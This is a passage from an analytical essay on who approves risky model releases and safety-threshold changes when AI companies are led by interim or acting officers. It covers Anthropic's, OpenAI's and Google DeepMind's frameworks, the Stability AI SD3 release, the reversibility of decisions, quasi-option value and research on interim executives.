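The two officers are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models and the reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The two officers then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. They promptly send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors, so the directors ordinarily hear about the decision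 after it has been made.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so a release can fall between two reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, but neither this analysis nor the officer's approval requires a board vote.

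The officers do need explicit approval of the Risk Report from both the board and the Trust if an argument about what the policy calls marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. The argument is that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' systems impose similar risks anyway. This requirement is in the policy's third version, from February 2026, which also dropped an earlier pledge to pause when safeguards fell behind, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

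The marginal-risk rule suits interim leaders, who may feel pressed to answer a competitor's launch before the permanent chief executive arrives. A competitor's earlier release is the kind of reason that should go to the directors. But the policy has no rule on who decides whether that reason plays a major role. Officers who want to avoid a vote could attribute the same decision to the strength of their safeguards and mention the competitor only as background. An acting officer in doubt should ask the board, since an unnecessary vote does little harm.

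Changes to the policy follow a stricter process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the Board must approve them "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Trust), whether they tighten or loosen the policy. This process doesn't prevent an acting officer from being cautious, because the April 2026 version made clear that Anthropic may pause development or deployment even when the policy doesn't require it.

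An interim leader who served six months at Anthropic could well face a proposed amendment to its safety policy. The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and three of the four revisions after the February rewrite changed the definition of a danger threshold.

Anthropic promises to "maintain the position" of Responsible Scaling Officer, which presumably means somebody must fill it during an absence. The policy doesn't define a stand-in's powers or stop one person from being both Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive. If the Responsible Scaling Officer became interim chief executive and kept the old job, as Colette Kress kept the finance post at Nvidia, the same person would give both signatures. A board can prevent this by naming a different second signatory in the mandate.

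Staff have some protection against an acting officer who does the job badly. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive outside that officer's reporting line. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, they must be able to take it to at least one director. These rules should also cover an acting officer, though it would help if the company told staff so.

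### What Anthropic's Trust can and cannot stop

The Trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), published after the company's shares began trading on 19 November. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it has indirect power because it can elect and remove the directors who make up the board's majority, and the board can remove the chief executive.

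This power is strong but slow to use. Trustees who disliked an interim chief executive's release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model would probably be public before they had finished. The Trust has some quicker tools. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026). But the company asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, so their judgement will usually come after the decision has taken effect.

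The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard on the company's share-sale filing. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires approval from the board and doesn't mention this committee, so the two members can give that approval only if the board has formally delegated the power to them.

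Critics doubt that the Trust would prevail in a serious dispute. All seven co-founders acting together can dissolve it if a majority of the voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over, for example, whether to spend two more months testing a model. thezvi reaches a similar conclusion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and adds that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Dissolving the Trust would be slow and public, so the threat of dissolution matters more to the company's long-term direction than to one release. It could still affect an interim leader who is also a co-founder, because that person, unlike an outside interim leader, would have a say in whether the Trust survives.

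Anthropic has planned for its founders' departure. Once most of them have left and their special voting shares no longer exist, its directors will serve staggered three-year terms so that no single election can replace the whole board. Its published safety policy has no equivalent plan for when its Responsible Scaling Officer is unexpectedly absent.

### Loosening a rule without amending it

A company can permit more without changing its policy, by interpreting the policy more loosely. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and an acting officer presumably makes them too. If a threshold is vague, deciding that a model hasn't reached it can have the same effect as raising the threshold.

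Staff have already had trouble telling a policy amendment from ordinary work. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its testers had replaced the tasks named in its first policy for measuring how well a model works on its own. The policy was ambiguous and may have required a formal update first. Anthropic thought the new tests were better, and nothing suggests that they were meant to let a model pass. But the same freedom would be worrying if an acting officer under pressure to launch had it. In the 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic moved away from having the board approve tests in advance because it thought the best tests change too often.

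Anthropic's policy also leaves room to change safeguards. Each Risk Report describes the protections in place, and Anthropic promises either to keep to that description or to report noteworthy departures from it, generally in a later report. Under the policy, the company should try hard to ensure that ongoing changes, which the policy expressly contrasts with temporary ones, don't significantly increase the risk. A temporary relaxation is the change an interim leader is most likely to make, and the directors might not read about it for several months. Anthropic makes a firmer promise that its safeguards against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons will stay as strong or get stronger over time.

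The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the whole arrangement rests on trust because the company can change the policy at any time. This understates the board's role in approving new text, but it fairly describes the decisions that the policy leaves to the officers. An interim leader has had less time than a permanent one to earn that trust.

In July 2026, Anthropic settled a doubtful threshold by revising its policy rather than leaving the question to an officer's private reading. The threshold was whether AI has "dramatically accelerated" AI research. People inside and outside a company may disagree about whether it has been met if overall progress is steady but would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic's new version says that such a case does not count. Acting officers should also revise the written policy whenever a new interpretation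 would permit more than the previous one.

### Google DeepMind and its parent

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a serious danger without extra safeguards. The February 2025 version allowed general release of a model at one of these levels only after a corporate governance body had accepted the safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are sufficient. It named internal councils at Google DeepMind and Google as examples, and did not give the decision to the head of Google DeepMind. A further version followed in September 2025.

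Committee approval has an advantage during a vacancy because a council can keep meeting after one member leaves. However, as with G42's governance board, no published rule specifies whether an acting member can vote.

The head of Google DeepMind reports to Google's chief executive, who can approve or reject the division's plans without persuading a separate board. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over from Demis Hassabis in August 2026 with no interim period.

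A parent organisation with a suitable insider ready can appoint a permanent leader immediately and avoid having an interim one. This is the simplest way to keep interim leaders from making hard-to-reverse decisions, but it doesn't help when a leader falls ill or resigns without warning. A new permanent leader may also know as little about pending releases as an interim leader would, though they will at least be there to deal with the results.

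An acting head of such a division would need two separate approvals for a risky release. The parent's chief executive can accept the commercial consequences, while the safety council judges the safety case. The parent's approval of a launch date shouldn't count as acceptance of the safety case, particularly if the person who approved the date hasn't read the case.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
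|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | The leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | A governance body, for models at a critical capability level |
| Who may amend the rules | The leadership for the Preparedness Framework; no named approver for the Frontier Governance Framework | The board, after consulting the Trust | No named approver |
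| Who can overrule them | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The board directly, and the Trust by replacing directors | Google's management |
| Vacant or acting posts | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

### Legal duties that apply whoever is in charge

Three sets of public rules require notices in addition to these internal approvals. The duties fall on the company, so they apply whether a permanent or an acting leader made the decision. If the company misses a deadline, it can't use the acting head of safety's ignorance of that deadline as an excuse.

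California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification for the change within 30 days. OpenAI's own procedure sets the same deadline and requires a full assessment of the framework at least once every 12 months.

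The duty to comply prevents an interim leader from ignoring a published threshold. The duty to explain is a weaker constraint because it applies after the change. An interim leader could loosen a rule, approve a release under it and hand over the post before the 30 days were up. The successor would then have to publish reasons for a decision they had no part in. Companies can avoid this by requiring the written justification before the change takes effect, while the interim leader is still available to answer questions.

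The law also leaves a gap between the framework it requires from a company and the company's voluntary one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers practices that its Frontier Governance Framework doesn't. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised that document as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If an acting officer loosens only the voluntary framework, the company may owe California no notice. The officer therefore has to check both documents, and a change that doesn't legally require notice isn't necessarily minor.

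In the European Union, companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks (dangers on the scale of large cyberattacks or the loss of control over a model) must keep a safety framework and record how and why they change it. They must give the European Commission's AI Office access to an updated framework within five business days of confirming it, and submit a report on each covered model when they put it on the European market. The code also expects companies to assign responsibility for overseeing these risks, and OpenAI has assigned it to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. An interim leader of OpenAI may therefore have to satisfy the subsidiary's board as well as the parent company's.

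New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. An interim leader who takes over during the winter holidays should find out on the first day who files these reports.

None of these rules requires a regulator to approve a release or a change of threshold in advance. They make it easier for outsiders and successors to see what happened, but the company's own board has to prevent a bad decision.

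### A higher threshold on a Friday afternoon

Suppose Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is on leave and an acting officer wants to raise the threshold for automated AI research. The company currently considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The acting officer thinks doubling is too sensitive a test and wants to change it to tripling.

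In the policy's own illustration, a normal year of progress is equivalent to multiplying the computing power behind a model by nine. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for a factor of 81, and tripling it fits in three, for a factor of 729. The acting officer's proposal to move the threshold from doubling to tripling would therefore require an annual gain nine times larger before the threshold applies.

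The proposal needs the following approvals and notices:

1. The chief executive must join the acting officer in proposing it. If the chief executive is also an interim, the board should hear that neither proposer holds the post permanently.
2. The Trust must have a chance to comment. The policy gives it no veto over an amendment and sets no minimum period for consultation, so a telephone call on Friday evening might technically be enough.
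3. The board must approve the change, or the safety and risk committee if the board has delegated the power to it.
4. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, with the difference recorded in its changelog.
5. The lawyers must check whether the compliance documents for California and the EU use the same threshold. If they do, the company has 30 days to publish its reasons in California and five business days to give the AI Office the new text. After New Year the lawyers must check New York's requirements as well.

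The directors also need to know what else depends on the threshold. A model that crosses it is "highly capable" under the policy, which triggers an outside review of any Risk Report from which the company has removed important information. Crossing it also activates some of Anthropic's promises to delay development, for example when the company has a clear lead over its competitors. Raising the threshold would postpone both the review and these promises. An acting officer who had spent only a few weeks with the policy could easily present the change as a technical correction to one definition.

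The timing would also attract suspicion. In November 2026, just before its shares were listed, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). A company that raises a threshold as its models approach it will have to explain why the old figure was wrong and why nobody noticed earlier.

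None of this can sensibly happen on a Friday afternoon. It doesn't need to, because the acting officer can send the chief executive a draft with the reasons for the change and leave the existing threshold in force.

At OpenAI, the interim head of safety systems could make a similar proposal under the Frontier Governance Framework with fewer formal obstacles. No published rule would stop the new threshold from taking effect before any director had read it. The interim head should therefore ask the legal department to name the person approving the change.

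## Judging how far a decision can be undone

Knowing whose approval a decision needs doesn't tell an interim leader how much of it a successor could undo. Four questions help to settle that:

1. Can the company withdraw the act?
2. How long does withdrawal take?
3. What harm remains afterwards?
4. Who besides the company must agree to the withdrawal?

A bad enough answer to any one of these questions makes a decision hard to reverse. For example, a company might be able to withdraw a model within an hour, without anyone's permission, and still leave lasting harm.

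For the second question, the time should be counted from when the mistake happens. If staff need three weeks to notice that a hosted model is helping people write malware, and one hour to switch it off, the reversal has taken three weeks and an hour. Many companies could shorten that time more by monitoring the model closely than by building a faster off switch.

The table applies the questions to seven kinds of decision. The times are rough and will vary between companies.

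| Decision | Can the company withdraw it? | How long does it take? | What stays behind? | Who else must agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Only its own download page | Minutes for the page; no limit for the copies | Copies, modified versions, models trained on the outputs | Everyone who holds a copy |
| Hosted release | Yes | Minutes in an emergency, weeks with normal notice | Outputs, including those used to train other models; disrupted customers | Nobody, unless a contract promises access |
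| Irrevocable licence | Only for later versions | No limit for the version already licensed | Users' rights in that version | Every licensee |
| Deletion of weights or safety records | Only if another copy exists | Hours from a backup, months to retrain a model | A gap in the evidence; a retrained model that differs from the original | Whoever holds the other copy |
| Dissolution of a safety team | In part | Months of hiring | Lost staff and knowledge; tests that nobody ran | The former staff |
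| Long government or customer contract | On the contract's terms | The notice period or the rest of the term | Fees; systems that the customer built around the model | The customer |
| Changed threshold in a safety framework | Yes | A day to several months | Models released under the changed rule; a precedent | Usually nobody outside the company |

### Open-weight and hosted releases

Companies often withdraw hosted models, usually with notice. In January 2026, GitHub announced that in five weeks it would drop Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex from Copilot, its programming assistant, which offers models from several developers. It asked users to change their workflows before then (GitHub, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, retiring a model this way means that customers have to move to a new version and researchers lose a model they were studying or using for comparison.

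Five weeks' notice is far too long if a model is dangerous, though it is fine for retiring an outdated one. An interim leader should therefore check before the launch whether any contract requires the company to give notice even in an emergency. If one does, the answer to the fourth question must include the customer's agreement.

If another developer has trained its own model on a hosted model's answers, that developer's model will keep working after the hosted model is taken offline.

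People also modify the copies after an open-weight release. Hobbyists in the online community Civitai modify Stability AI's image models, and 404 Media reported that the limits of the company's original model won't stop them from building on it. A safeguard in the published version may be missing from the versions people use a year later, so a successor would have to deal with models the company never made.

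### Stability AI from March to July 2024

Stability AI published a model's weights while interim leaders ran the company. Most of the dates are public, but the name of whoever approved the release is not.

Stability AI announced Emad Mostaque's resignation on Friday 22 March 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Stability AI CEO Resigns and Calls for ‘Transparent’ AI Governance*. *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) dates the announcement to Saturday, possibly because the blog post went up late on Friday. Stability AI said its board had appointed Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte to lead the company while it searched for a permanent chief executive. The chairman, Jim O'Shaughnessy, expected the pair to lead the company in "developing and commercializing" its products. The company announced no limits on their powers.

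Mathews and Garfinkle report that before the resignation, the board consisted of Mostaque, two other executives and O'Shaughnessy. Mostaque gave up his seat, so unless someone else joined, executives held two of the three remaining seats. According to VentureBeat, Mostaque wrote that his shares gave him a majority of the board's votes. If he kept those shares, the interim leaders who replaced him may still have ultimately answered to him.

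Wong and Laforte inherited the plan to publish Stable Diffusion 3, which the company had unveiled in February (SiliconANGLE, 2024). On 25 March, three days after the pair took over, Laforte wrote on X that "the plan hasn't changed" and that staff were still improving the model for an open release with its code and weights, according to INCPAK. By 3 June he had announced the release date on stage with the chip maker AMD, The Decoder reported. Stability AI's *Reflecting on Computex Taipei and the Exciting Journey Ahead* confirms that he did so during AMD's keynote at the Computex trade fair.

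Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June (SiliconANGLE, *Stability AI releases SD3 Medium*, 2024). They were free for researchers and other non-commercial users, while small companies paid from $20 a month.

On 25 June Stability AI (2024) announced that Prem Akkaraju would become chief executive immediately. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, became executive chairman of a largely new board, and Wong and Laforte went back to their old jobs. The company also reported more than two million downloads of Stable Diffusion 3 since its launch 13 days earlier.

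Laforte announced the release, and since he and Wong were running the company, they probably made or at least confirmed the final decision. Stability AI did not name an approver or mention a board vote in its announcements. The directors may have approved the release privately or treated it as ordinary business at a company known for open models. Fortune (2024) reported that Akkaraju was involved with Stability AI before his official appointment, so he may have known about the release in advance, but no public evidence shows that he approved it.

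Stability AI replaced the licence on 5 July, ten days into Akkaraju's tenure, and admitted in its *License Update* that the first one had caused "confusion and concern". The new terms let anyone with annual revenue of up to $1 million use the model commercially for free and removed a limit on the number of images. The company edited its June announcement to match, but one paragraph still lists the old research licence.

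The June decision therefore had two parts. The new leadership could rewrite the licence within days, but it could have recalled the weights only if everyone who had downloaded them had cooperated.

The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, both that terms can be changed after release and that weights can't be recalled. The July revision made the company's terms more generous, which users had every reason to accept, so it doesn't prove that a successor could have imposed stricter terms on people who already had the model. Nobody tried to recall the weights either, and a 2026 copy of the model's download page, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, still offers them. The conclusion that recall was impossible rests on how easily people can copy files, not on a failed attempt.

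Before the launch, the company believed the model was much better than its predecessor in most cases. Users quickly found that it drew bodies badly. If the company had offered only hosted access for the first few weeks, it might have heard the same complaints while it could still hold back the weights. An interim leader can start any open-weight release with hosted access alone, which briefly delays the release of the weights.

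### Irrevocable licences

A licence is the legal permission to use a copy. If it is irrevocable, the company can't withdraw it from users who keep to its terms. A successor can offer the next version on stricter terms, but existing users keep their rights to the old one.

The permission in Stability AI's July licence is expressly "revocable", but the rest of the text makes this less useful to a successor than it sounds. The termination clause (Stability AI, 2024) lets the company end the agreement when a user breaks the rules, and mentions no other grounds. In the *License Update*, the company also promised never to ask users who follow the rules to delete their images or modified models. If a later chief executive tried to withdraw the model from everyone, a court might have to weigh the word "revocable" against that promise. The company's own right to use suggestions that users send in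 is plainly irrevocable.

A reasonable argument for irrevocable terms is that a business building a product on a model wants assurance that a new chief executive can't withdraw its permission, and may choose a competitor's model otherwise. An interim leader can partly address this concern by promising a long notice period, which restricts the successor less than a permanent grant.

A revocable licence can help a successor undo a release that was a commercial mistake, but it barely makes an unsafe release more reversible. A company with lawyers will usually stop using a model when its permission ends. Somebody using the model to produce abusive images has already ignored the licence and will ignore its withdrawal too.

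### Deleting weights and safety records

If a leader deletes a model and no other copy exists, a successor can only train a replacement, which would be expensive and would not behave identically. Deletion is easy to mistake for routine housekeeping because it can take seconds and needs nobody's agreement outside the company.

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists (Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). One reason it gave was that it did not want to be "irreversibly closing any doors", and it described the step as small and cheap.

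That description is useful evidence because it comes from a company that would have to pay the bill. Keeping a model available to users is the expensive part. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers, whereas stored weights don't need chips kept ready to run them. An interim leader who deletes a retired model to save money therefore gives up an option that costs little to keep.

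Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Because the model was popular, the company made an exception and did not shut it down entirely, but it has promised nothing similar for later models. It only hopes to make past models public again at some point. An interim leader's successor can bring a model back from stored weights if staff also keep the software needed to run it.

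In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. The promise also doesn't cover models that were never released to the public or used significantly inside the company. Staff might have shelved such a model because it behaved alarmingly in tests, and an investigator could later want to examine it more than any other.

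Safety records need their own protection. Testers can repeat an experiment if the model's weights are stored, but nobody can recreate an incident log or the messages in which colleagues disagreed about the first result. If an interim leader deletes these records, the successor may be unable to establish why the company released a model. Deletion also helps anyone whose mistakes the records would reveal, which is a good reason not to let that person order it.

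Even when deletion looks like the cautious choice, for example because the company fears that thieves will steal a dangerous model, staff can instead encrypt the weights, disconnect the storage and require two people to open it. This removes most of the danger and leaves the decision about deletion to the successor.

### Teams, contracts and thresholds

If an interim leader disbands a safety team, a successor can quickly restore its name and budget but cannot make its former members return. By then many will have other jobs, and some will no longer trust the company. New recruits can learn the team's written procedures faster than its unwritten knowledge of which tests tend to miss problems.

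Stability AI's experience suggests why such a loss is easy to underrate. Three of the five researchers who wrote the core Stable Diffusion research had left by the time Mostaque resigned, VentureBeat reported, citing Forbes, yet the company went on releasing models. They were not a safety team, but dissolving one may have just as little visible effect on the release schedule, because tests that are no longer run can't reveal problems that might delay a release.

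A company can usually pay to leave a long contract, and its board can compare that cost with the cost of staying. If the customer is a government that has built an emergency call centre around the model, the payment may matter less than the disruption, because even a lawful exit could interrupt a service that people depend on. Contracts can also make other decisions harder to reverse. For example, a guarantee of uninterrupted access for five years makes it harder to withdraw a hosted model.

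If the deal can't wait for the successor, the interim leader can ask for a break clause that lets the company leave within 90 days of a permanent appointment. The customer will probably want a better price in return, and the board can judge whether keeping the choice open is worth the extra cost.

Changing a threshold back is mostly paperwork, and how long it takes depends on who has to approve the amendment. But if the looser threshold led the company to publish a model's weights, nobody can reverse that release, even if a successor could restore the old threshold in a day.

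Loosening a threshold also sets a precedent that remains after the company restores the old figure. The next person who wants a looser threshold can point out that the company has used one before, and this argument will be more persuasive if nothing went visibly wrong. A written note explaining why the company reversed the change weakens it.

### How a reversible label can mislead

People can split one decision into steps that each look easy to undo. Stability AI previewed its model in February, reassured users in March, announced a release date on stage in June, and then published the model. It could have cancelled after any of the first three steps, though cancelling after the June announcement with AMD would have disappointed a business partner as well as users. Product launches normally work this way, and there is no evidence that anyone divided the process up to avoid scrutiny. But a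 reviewer who looked at each step alone would have found nothing irreversible until publication.

The same error can occur with thresholds. Suppose an acting head of safety raises a risk limit by 10% and describes the change as minor. Six such increases compound to a rise of about 77%. A board that would have refused a 77% rise might never see the total, particularly if two interim leaders made three increases each.

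The company should judge how reversible a whole plan is by its last step, and identify in advance the latest point at which it can still stop. Approval for an open-weight release should come before that point and cover publication itself. Each proposal to change a threshold should show the change from the figure the last permanent leader set, as well as the change from last month's.

The opposite mistake is to rely on a written power that the company can't enforce. When Stability AI terminates a user's licence, its terms require the user to delete the model and anything derived from it, including models trained on its outputs. But only commercial users have to register, so the company has no list of the others and can't tell whether they have complied.

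Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) has the same weakness. It took effect on 31 July 2025 and applies even to people who run the weights on their own machines. Its stated penalty is loss of access to the company's products and services, which matters little to someone who already has a working copy of the model. The company could still sue a user it could identify, which may deter businesses, but a lawsuit would not give a successor control over the model.

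A company may also have the written power to reverse a decision but be unable to do so in practice. A contract may permit emergency withdrawal when only one engineer knows how to do it, or a policy may require backups that nobody has tried to restore. A rehearsal exposes both problems. Before a hosted launch, staff can switch the model off for a few test accounts and measure how long that takes. Before a deletion, they can load the backup on another machine and check that the model runs.

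The interim leader shouldn't answer the four questions alone. An engineer who runs the servers can say how long a withdrawal would take, and the company's lawyer knows which customers could object. If neither can explain how the company would undo the act, the interim leader should treat it as hard to reverse, even if the policy calls it temporary.

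## Deciding now or waiting for the permanent leader

An interim leader may have the authority to publish a model's weights and know that nobody could recall them, but must still choose whether to decide now or leave the decision to the successor. Waiting keeps the choice open, but it delays the company and may bring no benefit. A director whose approval the interim leader needs faces the same choice.

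### What waiting is worth

The standard argument for waiting comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will later value it untouched. Building can't be undone, but an owner who waits can still build later if the area turns out to matter little. A comparison of today's expected costs and benefits therefore understates the case for waiting, because it ignores what the owner might learn. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

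Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the outcome is uncertain, the act is irreversible and the decision-maker can learn something by waiting. Even a decision-maker who cares only about the average result should take it into account, because it doesn't depend on a fear of risk.

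An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A company has a new model that is harmless with probability 0.9. Releasing a harmless model is worth 100 now and 90 after a delay. If the model is harmful, publishing its weights causes a loss of 700, including the harm to people outside the company. During the delay, reviewers run tests that catch 80% of harmful models and never block a harmless one.

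Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 700 = 20. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 700 = 67. The delay reduces the expected benefit by 9, but the review reduces the expected harm by 56. A sensible interim leader could still make the mistake of publishing now, because an expected value of 20 would be enough to justify a release in an ordinary business case.

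| | Release now | Release after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, review catches 80% of harmful models | 20 | 67 |
| Hosted, harm capped at 70, same review | 83 | 79.6 |
| Open weights, review catches nothing | 20 | 11 |

Suppose the release is hosted and the company can switch the model off soon enough to cap the harm at 70. Releasing now is worth 83, and waiting is worth 79.6. Even a perfect review would raise the value of waiting to just 81, so the interim leader should release now.

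If the review catches nothing, delaying the open-weight release is worth 11, which is less than publishing at once. Delay therefore helps only when it brings information or better judgement. An interim leader who leaves the decision to the successor and orders no tests is relying entirely on the successor's judgement. In this example, the successor would have to spot about 13% of harmful models to make up for the delay. Someone who has run releases before might well manage that, but a new chief executive from another industry might not.

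Waiting would still be worth 26.5 even if the reviewers wrongly blocked half of all harmless models. The result depends more on how the company counts harm. Waiting is better only if a harmful release causes losses of more than 112.5, and a company that counted only its own legal bills might estimate less than that. The interim leader should therefore check whose losses the estimate includes before relying on it.

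Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's original argument assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But some facts about a model emerge only when people use it, as Stability AI found. If the company learns nothing without releasing the model, delaying any release is worth much less, though starting with hosted access can supply some of that information.

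### Successive leaders and the unilateralist's curse

Postponing a decision also gives more people a chance to make it. This matters because of an effect described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Suppose several people want what is best for everyone, and each can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than they should, because only the person who most underestimates the harm has to decide to take it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

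The same reasoning applies to people who hold one post in turn, provided that a refusal leaves the question open and an approval settles it for good, as it does when weights are published. Suppose that a release would be a mistake, and that the departing leader, the interim leader and the successor each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all three refuse is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance that the model is released is 27.1%. Without the interim leader it would be 19%. The risk grows with each change of leader because staff who want the release can ask again, even if none of the leaders is reckless.

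If every approval needs a second person who judges independently and also errs 10% of the time, the chance of a wrong approval falls to 1% under each leader and about 3% across all three leaders.

Requiring a second signature also blocks more good releases. If each person independently refuses 10% of good releases, 19% will be refused when both must agree. However, the next leader can still approve a wrongly refused release later, while nobody can undo a wrong publication. A second approver is therefore worth having for open weights but much harder to justify for a routine hosted update.

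These figures assume independent judgement, which is rare inside one company. The interim leader, the director who countersigns and the successor may all rely on the same test report from the same team. In the table, each person's error rate stays at 10%, but the proportion of errors they have in common varies. In the middle row, a flawed report misleads everyone 5% of the time, and their other errors are independent.

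| How far errors are shared | Harmful release under three leaders, one approver each | The same, with a second approver each time |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| About half | 19.2% | 5.8% |
| Entirely | 10% | 10% |

The unilateralist's curse is weaker when successive leaders make the same errors, because a leader who repeats a predecessor's judgement adds no new chance of a mistake. Requiring a second signature also helps less in that case, and it achieves nothing when everyone relies on the same report. A board in that position would do better to pay for a separate set of tests than to add another signatory.

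The proposed remedy for the curse is a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone. An entry on the EA Forum (2022), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes three ways to apply it, which are to adopt a group decision procedure, talk to the others before acting, or adopt a norm of deferring to them. An interim leader can start by finding out whether the predecessor considered the release and, if they refused it, why. If the predecessor refused on safety grounds but the handover notes mention only that the release "slipped", the interim leader lacks evidence about its safety.

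*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the general principle, arguing that people who acted without society's consent have often done good. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. This is a serious objection to making inventors and dissidents wait for everyone's agreement, but a weaker objection to asking an interim leader to persuade one director, who can agree the same day.

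### How interim leaders have behaved elsewhere

The argument so far has been about honest mistakes, but some interim leaders want the permanent job, which may affect how they use their discretion.

The best evidence comes from accounting research. In *Passing Probation*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2015) examined 145 interim successions at American public companies between 2004 and 2008 for earnings management, which means using accounting judgements to make profits look better. For example, a company can report a higher profit this year by predicting that customers will leave fewer bills unpaid next year.

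According to the finance magazine CFO, the comparison covered 138 companies with interim chief executives. The researchers paired each with a company in the same industry that had lost its chief executive at about the same time but appointed a permanent successor. They matched the pairs on size, age, past performance and the circumstances of the departure. They measured how far accounting estimates during the interim period differed from those in the eight quarters before and after. The upward shift in estimates was almost 36% greater under interim leaders than under permanent successors.

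Inflating earnings also seems to have helped the interim leaders' careers. About 23% of them got the permanent job, and those who inflated earnings by one standard deviation more than average had a 6% better chance of it. The advantage was 18.9% where the board lacked financial expertise and only 3.0% where it had more, according to the University of South Carolina's *Earnings Management by Interim CEOs to Influence CEO Selection Processes*. Companies that promoted their interim leader did no better over the next one to three years than those that didn't, which counts against the explanation that the promoted leaders were more able.

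The study measured accounts rather than product releases, so how far it applies to AI companies is a matter of inference. The incentive is probably similar, because any harm from a launch may appear only after the board has chosen a permanent leader. Safety assessments also leave room for judgement, for instance over whether a worrying test result reflects the model or a badly designed test. However, many interim leaders at AI companies don't want the permanent job, and an interim head of safety might impress the board more by holding a model back. The finding about boards seems the most useful, because directors who can't interpret a safety report are poorly placed to notice that an interim leader has slanted it.

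The evidence on company performance is more mixed. Ballinger and Marcel found that American public companies performed worse under an interim chief executive. Whether the interim leader was also the chairman affected both this result and the company's long-term survival. A chairman who is also interim chief executive would help to approve their own requests, so these findings don't justify combining the two posts at an AI company.

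A later study by Vincent Intintoli, Andrew Zhang and Wallace Davidson examined chief executive departures between 1984 and 2007. According to the management magazine strategy+business, nearly three in four interim appointments followed a forced departure, and these appointments rarely led to poor performance. This supports the suspicion that a company's earlier troubles often explain the bad results. Whatever the cause, sales and profits are a poor guide to whether an interim leader should publish a model, because a harmful open-weight release could still greatly increase that year's revenue.

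Research on the US government points to the opposite fault, leaving hard problems alone. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025) examined posts that the president fills with the Senate's consent. In executive agencies, a "vacant" post usually has an acting official in it, so the study largely compares acting leaders with confirmed ones.

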